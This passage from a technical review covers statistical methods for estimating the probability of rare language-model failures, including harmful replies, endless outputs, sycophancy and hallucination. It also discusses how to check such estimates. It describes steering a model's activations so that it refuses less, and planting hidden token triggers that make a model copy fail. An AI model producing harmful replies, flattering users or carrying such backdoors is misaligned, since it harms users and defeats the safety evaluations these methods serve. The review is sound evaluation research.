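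On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS took 408 seconds per target token, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS. The gap in operations was larger, with GA-AMLS using about 800 times as many as QLD and 39 times as many as MHIS, so it achieved its lower loss with more compute.

By Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one GA-AMLS estimate takes as much arithmetic as about 7.6 million direct runs of the two-layer model. GA-AMLS also needs a separate estimate for each target token, while direct sampling can count every token in the same set of runs. Estimating all 256 tokens for one input distribution with GA-AMLS takes as much arithmetic as 1.9 billion direct runs, which would measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling is therefore the better choice for estimating the probabilities of many tokens on a model this small.

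The case for sampling in activation space is stronger for a large model. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, activation vectors with 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and reads prompts of 1,000 tokens. One run takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, while computing the logits from an activation takes about 10⁹. The same number of score evaluations would take as much arithmetic as 3,500 model runs, plus the runs needed to fit the prior. This assumes that the chains need no more steps in 4,096 dimensions than in 512, which is optimistic.

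### Activations that no text produces

Only finitely many prompts fit within a length limit, so they produce finitely many activation vectors. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call the rest of the space "holes". They study steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For models with smooth activation functions, they prove that the steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation. They also searched for matching prompts on three widely used models and found none. The Gaussian noise in a Langevin step also moves activations away from those that prompts produce, so practically every vector that GA-AMLS visits after its first move lies in a hole.

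This alone doesn't invalidate the estimate. A smooth curve fitted to adult heights can give a good estimate of the share of adults taller than two metres, even though it also assigns probability to heights that no living person has. The estimate goes wrong when the prior puts substantial probability in a failure region that prompts from D rarely or never reach, or too little in one that they do reach.

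Fitting the prior to recorded activations can fail badly when a model has a hidden eight-token trigger. The unit that detects the trigger outputs zero on all 65,536 inputs used to fit the prior, so the recorded activations contain no information about the trigger. GA-AMLS may still return a positive probability for the triggered token, but that number would come from unrelated variation in the activations. An analyst who gets a zero estimate from ITGIS can at least see that the search found nothing.

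Parulekar and Liu tested only models with one to four layers, and the evidence about activations in larger models is mixed. Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning from Students* that Student's t fits the activations of most language models better than a Gaussian does, usually with a single-digit ν and most often about 5. But they fitted pooled values without whitening them. Pooling Gaussian coordinates of very different widths also produces heavy tails, so their result doesn't show that whitened coordinates would have them.

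*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extreme activations persist through the middle layers and diminish in the final ones. But *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds that many modern models have coordinates with extreme values in the last layer, which push the model toward common words. When a common word would be wrong, the remaining coordinates counterbalance them. Producing a rare token may require this coordination, and a prior with independent coordinates can fail to capture it even if whitening has removed the correlations.

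A learned prior might capture such dependence. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which turn noise into samples step by step, on a billion activations from the middle layers of Llama models. For the smaller Llama model, the Fréchet distance between generated and real activations was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. This distance compares only means and covariances, so it can't be used to judge probabilities near 10⁻⁹, and an event that rare would appear only once on average in a billion activations. MALA would also need density ratios, which a diffusion model can provide only through a lengthy calculation at each proposal.

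## Prompts and replies of larger language models

Parulekar and Liu's MALA chains estimate how often a small transformer ranks one chosen token first. Developers of larger models usually care about whole replies, such as dangerous instructions or text that never stops. Neither this sampler nor any Langevin-type sampler in the studies below has yet estimated the probability of seriously harmful behaviour in a large model, and the existing estimates for harmful replies come from methods without Langevin steps. Researchers have run Markov chains on large models, but these chains used Metropolis steps without gradients and measured wasteful replies rather than dangerous ones.

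### Random prompts and endless replies

RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues released in September 2026, estimates how often a random prompt makes a model write far too much. It needs only prompts and replies, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. Each prompt starts as a standard Gaussian vector z with 200 coordinates. A second language model, the surrogate, supplies a table of token embeddings with mean μ and covariance C. For each of the prompt's 40 positions, RareTrap computes

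e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest to e_ℓ. Q is a fixed random matrix that carries the 200 coordinates into the embedding space. R_ℓ is a fixed random rotation that differs between positions, so one vector can produce 40 different tokens. Nothing in this procedure makes the tokens form a sentence, and most of the prompts are probably gibberish.

Eshra and colleagues count a reply as a failure if it reaches 20,000 tokens. In separate experiments on open models, they measure repetition with the score 1 − D₂D₃D₄ and count a reply as a failure if it scores at least 0.99. Dₙ is the number of distinct n-token sequences in the reply divided by the total number of n-token sequences in it.

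The sampler is subset simulation with 1,000 particles, keeping the top 10% at each level. To make a new particle from a survivor, it does the following:

1. Add a uniform random number between −w and w to each coordinate of z. Accept each change separately, with probability min{1, exp((z_d² − z_d′²)/2)}.
2. Convert the resulting vector to a prompt, run the model once and score the reply.
3. Keep the new vector if the score is at or above the current level. Otherwise, repeat the old one.

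Accepting or rejecting each of the 200 coordinates separately avoids the low acceptance rate of a single decision about all of them, and the whole update still takes only one model call. The table shows results for two commercial models from earlier in 2026, with prompts built from the small open model Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model and reasoning effort | Length that counts as failure | Estimated probability | Model calls |
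|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 1,900 |

For Claude at high effort, direct sampling with 3,700 calls would produce about one failure and a relative error of 90%. Ideal splitting would have a relative error of 17%, or about 30% if the chain's states are moderately correlated (φ = 3 in the earlier formula). For GPT-5.4, direct sampling with 1,900 calls would give a relative error of 20%. Ideal splitting would lower this to 13%, but with the same correlation the error would be 19%, so splitting would gain almost nothing.

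The two models' results are hard to compare because their settings differ. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. If a blocked prompt counts as a short reply, the probability among prompts that pass the filter is about 1.2 × 10⁻³. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the entire budget, so the user would have seen no text. Both models used their default random sampling, so their estimates include randomness in the reply as well as in the prompt.

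The choice of surrogate affects the estimates as much as the choice of model. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote endless replies to 55% of prompts built from its own embeddings, but to only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues describe such shifts as up to two orders of magnitude, and this factor of 59 is the largest in their results. Neither choice of surrogate gives consistently higher estimates. Because of this dependence on the surrogate, they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

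"Estimating the Probability of Rare Model Failures with Markov Chain and Langevin Sampling" compares RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations, with five RareTrap runs in each. The RareTrap averages all fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. The paper limits its claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities that these checks covered. It also notes that tied scores can bias the estimate and that the software does not account for them.

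### Finding the prompts that cause wrong answers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use prompts that a person might send. They take school maths problems and replace names and numbers with placeholders, which gives about 100,000 versions of each problem. They measure how often a majority vote over several replies gives a wrong answer. Their input distribution P gives every version equal probability.

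The errors clustered heavily. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In one example, the model correctly reduced the problem to 84 × 2/7 but then answered 12 instead of 24.

The cross-entropy method uses this clustering to build an importance-sampling distribution Q, without a Markov chain:

1. Start with Q equal to P, and draw a batch of problems from Q.
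2. Collect the problems that the model gets wrong, and weight each by P/Q.
3. For each placeholder, compute the weighted share of failures that contain each value.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way toward those shares, and repeat for ten rounds.

The final estimate uses samples from a mixture that includes P with a share λ, so every importance weight is at most 1/λ, or 10 when λ = 0.1.

On one problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method needed 156 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Most of the other gains were below 10, and some were close to 1. The gains were largest when a few values caused most of the failures. Kim and colleagues count each vote as one inference, although a vote of 16 replies takes 16 model runs.

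The name refers to 99.999% reliability, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but the experiments mostly achieve relative errors of about 1% at failure rates around 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. Lower rates are harder because Q stays equal to P until a batch contains a failure. With p = 10⁻⁵ and ten batches of 10,000 problems, there is a 37% chance that no batch contains one. Q also treats the placeholders as independent, so, like ITGIS, it can represent which individual values lead to failures but not which combinations do.

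### Rewriting the end of a reply

With the prompt fixed, the input distribution D becomes the model's own distribution over replies. Dorman and Gillman sample tilted versions of this distribution with transition path sampling, a method that chemists developed for rare molecular events. One step is simple:

1. Choose a random position in the current reply x.
2. Keep the text up to that position and let the model write a new ending, which gives a reply y.
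3. Move to y with probability min{1, exp[(s(y) − s(x))/T]}. Otherwise, keep x.

The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the probability of y's new ending appears in both the target probability of y and the probability of proposing y. The same happens for the reverse move. If replies vary in length, the ratio in the rule must also be multiplied by the old length divided by the new length, because the position is chosen uniformly. The sampler needs no gradients or token probabilities. Every proposal is text the model could generate, so the sampler can move from "New York" to "Los Angeles" without passing through "Los York".

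At strong tilts, the chain may still never change the opening of the reply it started with. Cutting the reply near its start replaces nearly all of it with an ordinary ending, which usually has an ordinary score. If that lowers the score by 5 at T = 0.5, the chain accepts the move about once in 22,000 attempts. Most accepted moves therefore change only the last part of the text.

Dorman and Gillman tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They fixed a prompt about a forest animal and sampled continuations of 100 tokens. One score was the log probability of the continuation. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates how much schooling a reader needs:

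4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A high score is a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour, since the model is supposed to write for small children. For each type of score, the researchers ran chains toward both high and low values, at ten strengths of tilt with 40,000 steps each, then combined the samples with MBAR. This took about 400 million tokens per type of score, roughly the same number of tokens as the 4.2 million direct samples used for comparison.

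The combined estimates reached densities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could detect. No independent reference values exist at such low densities, so the main evidence of accuracy is internal. When Dorman and Gillman compared estimates from the full chains with those from the first half of each chain, some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that the estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

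The sampled stories that scored as least readable were often highly repetitive. One contained an invented name with the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the formula counts as one very long word. The model gave such text a high probability once the repetition had started. A harm score could have similar flaws, so an analyst should read some of the failures before reporting their probability.

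### Harmful replies

Angell and colleagues measure something closer to what developers fear. For each of the 313 harmful requests described earlier, they estimate the probability that a random reply is harmful according to a trained judge. They use importance sampling, with a less safe version of the same model as the proposal. To make this version, they alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. Each reply x then gets the weight

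w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | earlier text) / q(xₜ | earlier text),

where p is the original model and q is the altered one.

The weight of a reply is a product of ratios over hundreds of tokens, so it can vary enormously. Suppose the average squared ratio under q is 1.05 at every token, independently of the others. Over 200 tokens, the average squared weight is then about 17,000. Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by mixing the original model's probabilities into the altered model's, and by switching to the original model partway through the reply. Every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly one. If the switch comes after 20 tokens in the example, the average squared weight is about 2.7. Angell and colleagues choose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, again using a cross-entropy criterion.

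On five models with up to about 14 billion parameters, estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 500 weighted replies can give a usable estimate, whereas 500 direct samples would give an estimate of zero 95% of the time.

They also estimated sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up) on two of the models. For each trait, they used 20 harmless but leading questions, and a larger model judged the replies. Sycophancy was rarer than hallucination, and importance sampling helped more with sycophancy.

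The comparison with direct sampling supports the method only for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 10,000 replies contain one harmful reply on average, so the direct-sampling estimate has a relative error of 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful reply.

Some of their estimates are far below that range. The estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. If this came from 1,000 replies, as in the main experiment, every harmful reply in the sample had a weight of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, so it was at least 200 million times more probable under the altered model than under the original. The original model may have more likely harmful replies that the altered model rarely produces, in which case the true probability could be much higher.

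### Alternatives for whole replies

An ideal sampler would know, at every point in a reply, how likely the rest is to end in failure. Write ψ(x₁…xₜ) for that probability. The best distribution over the first t tokens is then

p(x₁…xₜ) · ψ(x₁…xₜ) / p(failure).

This is the same zero-variance proposal, written for partial replies. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses this kind of target, with learned "twist" functions in place of the unknown ψ. The method extends many partial replies in parallel and copies those with the highest weights. ψ is hard to compute because its value before the first token is the failure probability itself. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out, learning the twists for a yes-or-no event also requires examples of failures, which are hard to get when failures are rare.

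Weighted ensembles, from Liu and colleagues, don't need to learn anything. The original model writes every token, and the method only changes how many copies of each partial reply continue:

1. Start N empty replies, each with weight 1/N.
2. Extend all of them by a few tokens.
3. Group them into bins that should separate promising beginnings from unpromising ones.
4. Within each bin, copy or drop replies at random in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the results.
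5. Repeat until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

Two promising beginnings with a total weight of 0.001 might become 100 copies with a weight of 10⁻⁵ each. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but poor bins increase its variance. A harm score gives little information about the first few words of a reply, so Liu and colleagues group early text by the model's internal activations and later text by the score.

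*Estimating the Probability of Rare Model Failures with Markov Chain and Langevin Sampling* tested the method on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method then used 14,336 replies per run. The table's last column compares each method's variance with that of direct sampling, excluding the computation needed to train or tune the method. The direct sampling row comes from its variance formula.

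| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| Reweighting a less safe model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |

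By this measure, only the last version beats direct sampling, and only by about a factor of two. That version also returned zero in only about 3% of runs, whereas direct sampling would do so in about 84%, an advantage the variance does not capture.

Liu and colleagues also estimated the probability of harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 replies per run. In the three categories of request they highlight, the weighted ensemble's average estimate differed from the reference by 14% to 26%, which was closer than the other methods came. But these probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that direct sampling could estimate them to within 10% with about 2,500 to 40,000 replies. A more distinctive benefit is that developers can reuse the same samples after broadening the definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the weighted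 ensemble's estimates stayed close to the reference, while those of the two methods with special proposals were about 60% too low.

Four of the same researchers proposed an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo in August 2026. Liu and colleagues group it with methods that learn a proposal and then reweight. Their comparison uses the 2024 version, so it doesn't show whether the levels help.

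Iterative unalignment, which retrains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, has the strongest evidence at very low probabilities. The training penalizes the copy for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. It needs no examples of the event, only a smooth signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. When the event is the appearance of a particular word, the signal is that word's average log probability.

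These estimates could be checked against reference values calculated from ordinary replies. For each reply, the model's probabilities for the chosen word are added up at every position until the word first appears or the reply ends. The average of this sum is exactly the probability that the word appears at all. Because every reply contributes to the average, even if the word never occurs in it, the reference values had errors of about 1% at probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

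On GPT-2 Small, 128 samples after training kept 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 for typical events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. For events in this range on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, direct sampling took a median of 5,670 times as much computation as the method, including its training. Events requiring three words in any order were harder, and direct sampling took at most 11 times as much computation for them. For more common events, training can take far more computation than it saves.

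The same researchers also ran Dorman and Gillman's sampler on these word events. It found none with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, although it had a much smaller budget than in its original experiment.

All of these tests measured single words, word combinations or a simple profanity score. For an agent that might delete important data, the researchers suggest training on the probability that it issues a delete command, since the failure requires one. No one has yet tested whether such a signal would cover all the important ways a real failure could happen.

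### From test prompts to deployment

The estimated probability of a harmful reply to one prompt can be a poor guide to the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request. One paraphrase of the request about gender raised Phi-4's estimate from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lower estimate may be wrong, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful replies more often.

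Jones and colleagues therefore study how the elicitation probability varies across prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then

Pr[at least one of n prompts exceeds τ] = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 exceeds some dangerous level. An evaluation set of 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none, but 100,000 prompts in deployment will almost certainly contain at least one. The developer has to estimate how common such prompts are without having seen any.

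Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to study record floods, extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in the evaluation set. Suppose the elicitation probability is above 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and above 10⁻⁵ for one in 1,000. Extrapolating this pattern puts one prompt in a million above 10⁻², a forecast that depends entirely on the pattern continuing.

Jones and colleagues applied this approach to Claude 3 and 3.5 models, extrapolating from a small set of test prompts to a much larger one. Angell and colleagues explain that sampling replies took too much compute, so Jones and colleagues often used the probability of one fixed, handwritten output as a stand-in for that of harmful replies in general. Jones and colleagues also treated keywords in sampled replies as a sign of harmful information. The probability of a fixed output excludes all other wordings, so it can be far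 lower than the probability of the behaviour. Importance sampling over whole replies could replace this stand-in.

Angell and colleagues tested that combination on their 7,725 paraphrases. Using 30% of them, they accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same requests in both. Forecasting from a few thousand test prompts to billions of real ones requires extrapolating much further. The fitted curve also contains no information about any kind of dangerous prompt that real users send but the test set lacks.

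## Checking an estimate before relying on it

An analyst usually can't compare an estimate of 10⁻⁸ with a known value, because Markov chain and Langevin samplers are only needed where direct sampling is too slow. The analyst therefore has to rely on indirect checks, each of which detects some errors and misses others.

### Repeated runs and different starting points

The simplest check is to repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the estimates on a log scale. Each repeat should include tuning the step size, setting the levels and fitting the proposal, because runs that share any of these also share its errors. The log scale makes large disagreements visible. For example, estimates of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ average about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the largest is 1,000 times the smallest. If the estimates are unbiased, the analyst should still report their ordinary average. Averaging their logarithms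 and converting back would give a result about 14 times too low if the errors are Gaussian on a log scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

Repeated runs reveal random error, such as error from slow mixing, but not error that every run shares. When Parulekar and Liu repeated their runs, random error accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the log error.

Dorman and colleagues drew from their existing chains at random with replacement, recomputed the whole estimate, and repeated this 100 times to get a 96% interval. This interval can't account for failures that none of the chains found. Doubling the chain length changed their tail estimates by nearly as much as the interval's half-width. They concluded that longer chains would help more than additional ones, which reduce random error but not the bias from starting points.

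Starting chains in different places tests whether they all end up exploring the same distribution. The standard statistic for this is R̂ ("R-hat"):

R̂ ≈ √(1 + variance between chain averages / average variance within a chain).

Suppose four chains sample a target that has two regions, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If two chains start in each region and none crosses to the other, R̂ is about 5.9. If all four start in the region around 0 and stay there, R̂ is about 1.

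Analysts long accepted any R̂ below 1.1, but *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) cites a recommendation to lower the threshold to 1.01. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (Vats and Knudson, 2018) shows how lenient 1.1 is by converting R̂ to an equivalent number of independent draws. With five chains, an R̂ of 1.1 corresponds to about 24 independent draws in total, and 1.01 to about 250. Dorman and colleagues used a cutoff of 1.1.

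The traditional R̂ compares only the chains' averages, so it stays near 1 if they have the same average but different spreads. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) warns that this version provides little information about the tails and therefore about rare events. The paper's improved version replaces values with their ranks, repeats the calculation on distances from the median, and takes the larger result. An analyst can also compute R̂ on the failure indicator, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but the formula divides zero by zero if no chain contains a failure.

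### Effective sample size and the largest weight

For importance sampling, the largest share of the weight held by one sample is a useful check alongside the effective sample size. If w̃ᵢ is a failing sample's weight divided by the total for all failing samples, the two are:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ w̃ᵢ²

largest share = max w̃ᵢ.

*Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) records both the effective sample size and the largest share of the total weight held by one draw, because a small effective sample size or a large share can mean that a few draws determine the estimate. If the largest share is g, the effective sample size lies between 1/g and 1/g². A sample in which one draw holds 20% of the weight therefore has an effective sample size of at most 25, however many draws it contains. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) cautions that the formula for effective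 sample size only approximates a better measure that nobody can compute in practice.

Markov chains have a separate effective sample size, which is the number of sampled states divided by the autocorrelation time (the number of steps equivalent to one independent draw). Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size further.

The variance estimated from the samples is less reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any chosen tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however poor the proposal is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that when the true variance of the weights is infinite, the observed variance keeps growing as draws are added, which an analyst can check for.

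Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer to check the largest share of the total weight held by any single draw, averaged over repeated sets of draws, and suggest a threshold such as 1%. They also give an example where this check fails. Suppose the proposal draws uniformly from a million items, while the target has just over half its probability on one item and the rest spread evenly over the others. A set of 1,000 draws misses that item 99.9% of the time. When it does, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000 and the largest share is 0.1%. These are the best possible values for 1,000 draws, even though the draws missed an item with more than half the target's probability.

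### Changing the step size, the threshold and the model

Halving the step size tests for ULA's bias. The analyst should double the number of steps at the same time, so that the chain covers about the same ground. For a standard Gaussian, the long-run estimates of P(X > 5) are as follows:

| Step size h | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.025 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| True value | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

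For small steps the bias is roughly proportional to h, so the analyst can cancel most of it by doubling the estimate at the smaller step and subtracting the one at the larger step. Doing this with the last two estimates gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is 3% too low. To detect the change between the first two estimates, the analyst needs a relative error of about 8% or less in each. MALA's long-run distribution doesn't depend on h, so if its estimate changes by more than random error, the chain is probably mixing poorly. With either sampler, the estimate may not change if the chain misses the same failure region at both step sizes.

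Another check is to lower the failure threshold until direct sampling becomes practical, then compare the direct estimate with the sampler's. At a probability of 10⁻³, 100,000 direct draws give a relative error of 10%. The comparison can reveal mistakes in the method or the code, such as an inverted weight or a missing Jacobian term, but it doesn't test anything that happens only beyond the milder threshold. It is also only as precise as the direct estimate. Ten failures in 10,000 draws give a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, so a sampler's estimate could be wrong by nearly a factor of two and still fall inside it. Eshra and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson intervals like this one, and the estimates from most individual RareTrap runs fell inside them.

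The most direct test of a sampler's reach is to plant a failure of known probability:

1. Choose a trigger whose probability under D is easy to calculate, such as particular tokens at three positions.
2. Train a copy of the model to fail on inputs that contain the trigger.
3. Draw inputs that contain the trigger, measure how often the copy fails on them, and multiply by the trigger's probability.
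4. Run the estimator on the copy without giving it any information about the trigger.

Suppose D picks each token uniformly from 100 possibilities, so the three-token trigger has probability 10⁻⁶, and the copy fails on 90% of inputs that contain it. If the estimate for the original model is 10⁻⁸, the estimate for the copy should be about 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The analyst also has to test inputs with only two of the three tokens, which are about 300 times as common as the full trigger. If the copy fails on 1% of those, its failure probability rises by about another 3 × 10⁻⁶, more than three times the planted probability.

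Recovering one planted failure is weak evidence that an estimator is reliable. Even if it recovers 20 out of 20, the 95% upper bound on the share it would miss is 14%. That bound covers only failures that resemble the planted ones, and a real failure may be harder to reach.

### How the standard diagnostics can all pass

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the model fails in two regions. In region A, which has probability 10⁻⁸, the first coordinate exceeds 5.61. In region B, which has probability 10⁻⁶, the second coordinate exceeds 4.75. The score rises steadily with the first coordinate, but the second coordinate affects it only inside B.

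An analyst makes ten multilevel splitting runs with 1,000 particles each, keeping 10% at each level, and uses 73,000 model evaluations in total. Even with ideal mixing, each evaluation has only about a one-in-a-million chance of landing in B, so there is about a 93% chance that all ten runs miss it. When they all miss, their estimates are around 10⁻⁸, which is 100 times too low.

| Check | Typical result when the sampler misses B |
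|---|---|
| Compare the ten runs | Standard deviation of about 27% |
| R̂ of the score | About 1 |
| Autocorrelation | Short, because the chains move freely within A |
| Draw 2,000 importance samples centred on A's boundary | Effective sample size of 270, largest share of 0.7% |
| Halve the length of the moves | Same estimate, within random error |
| Compare with direct sampling at a probability of 10⁻³ | Agreement, since B adds only 0.1% |
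| Plant a failure that resembles B | Estimate doesn't rise |

Only the planted failure reveals the problem, and only if the analyst thinks to plant one that the score doesn't lead to.

Chains can pass the R̂ convergence check without having found every peak of the target distribution. Vats and Knudson ran five random-walk chains on a target with two equally probable peaks, at 0 and 10, and started them all at 0. After 4,100 steps, R̂ had fallen below their strict threshold of 1.001625, but no chain had found the peak at 10.

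In *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, Brown (2026) proves that such failures are unavoidable for a sampler that draws every proposal from one fixed distribution. Two targets can have the same relative probabilities outside B but different total probabilities inside it. Until a proposal lands in B, chains for both make the same moves, so any diagnostic computed from their output gives the same result. If that result is correct for one target, it can be badly wrong for the other. With M proposals in total, the chance that none lands in B is (1 − q(B))^M, where q(B) is the probability that a single proposal does. A stricter R̂ threshold doesn't solve this, because Brown gives conditions under which R̂ passes any fixed threshold above 1 with probability approaching 1 while every chain's average is wrong. The same reasoning applies to random-walk Metropolis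 and MALA, because their moves don't depend on the density in regions where they have never made a proposal.

### Underestimates, zeros and one-sided bounds

If sampling misses a failure region, the estimate is usually too low, because the failure probability p is a sum over regions and the missing term is positive. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of this for importance sampling. It needs roughly exp(KL) draws, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of D conditioned on failure from the proposal, and with far fewer draws the estimate is very likely to be below p. For direct sampling, exp(KL) equals 1/p. Overestimates usually have other causes, such as a poorly estimated normalising constant or a prior that is too wide.

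A zero estimate means that the sampler found no failures. For n direct draws, this gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on p, but for importance sampling, 3/n bounds only how often the proposal produces failures. A bound on p also requires a limit on the weights. If the proposal draws from D with probability λ, no weight exceeds 1/λ, so the bound on p is 3/(λn). With λ = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, that is 3 × 10⁻³, the same bound that the roughly 1,000 draws from D would give alone.

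A positive estimate can provide a lower bound. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a times its average with probability at most 1/a. If p̂ is unbiased and never negative, then

p ≥ p̂/a with confidence of at least 1 − 1/a.

For 95% confidence, a is 20, so dividing an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ by 20 gives a lower bound of 10⁻⁸ on the failure probability. The bound holds even if the variance is infinite or the sampler misses a region.

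*Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) improves the bound with independent runs. The chance that all k estimates exceed a times the true probability p is at most 1/aᵏ. With five runs, the analyst can therefore divide the smallest estimate by 1.82 to get a lower bound on p with 95% confidence. An analyst who uses the largest estimate instead has to divide it by about 98 for the same confidence.

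These bounds require an estimator that is exactly unbiased, such as importance sampling with exact weights or splitting with fixed levels. Ratio estimates, MBAR, and adaptive splitting with Metropolis–Hastings moves don't qualify. If every run returns zero, the lower bound is zero.

An estimator can be unbiased without giving a useful upper bound on the failure probability p. For example, an estimator that returns zero 99.9% of the time and 1,000p otherwise is unbiased, but its usual result of zero is compatible with any p up to 10⁻³.

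### Errors in the reference and the judge

Even a reference value from direct sampling can be imprecise, as with the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. If a token appears four times in the 2³² samples, the 95% interval for its probability runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. The relative error falls from 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷.

Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated their comparisons using only tokens with at least 20 or at least 50 occurrences. When over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. But among tokens with 50 to 200 occurrences, where the reference error is at most 14%, GA-AMLS still had a lower loss than QLD on all three models.

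Errors by the judge that labels failures can be far larger. If f is the share of harmless replies that it flags and m is the share of real failures that it misses, the measured rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the true failure rate p is 10⁻⁶, the false-positive rate f is 10⁻⁴ and no failures are missed (m = 0), the measured rate is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and about 99% of the flagged replies are harmless. Subtracting f doesn't help unless the analyst knows it precisely, because a 1% error in f is as large as p. Measuring f to within 1% would take about 100 million harmless replies. By comparison, missing 20% of real failures lowers the estimate by only 20%.

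The flagged replies are much easier to review, because a million direct samples would contain about 101 of them, which a person could read in a day. With importance sampling, the reviewer should add up the weights of the confirmed failures instead of counting them. A sampler that follows the judge's score may also concentrate on inputs whose replies the judge wrongly flags, so a high rate of flagged replies among its samples doesn't show that the failures are real.

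### What to report

A report of a rare-failure estimate should state:

- the input distribution, the failure event and the judge's measured error rates
- the sampler, its step size, whether it used the Metropolis–Hastings correction, and the total number of model runs, including tuning
- the estimate from every run, including zeros, and where the chains started
- R̂, the effective sample size and the largest share of the weight, where they apply
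- the lowest probability at which direct sampling confirmed the method, with the interval
- which planted failures the method found and which it missed
- any lower or upper bound, with the assumptions behind it
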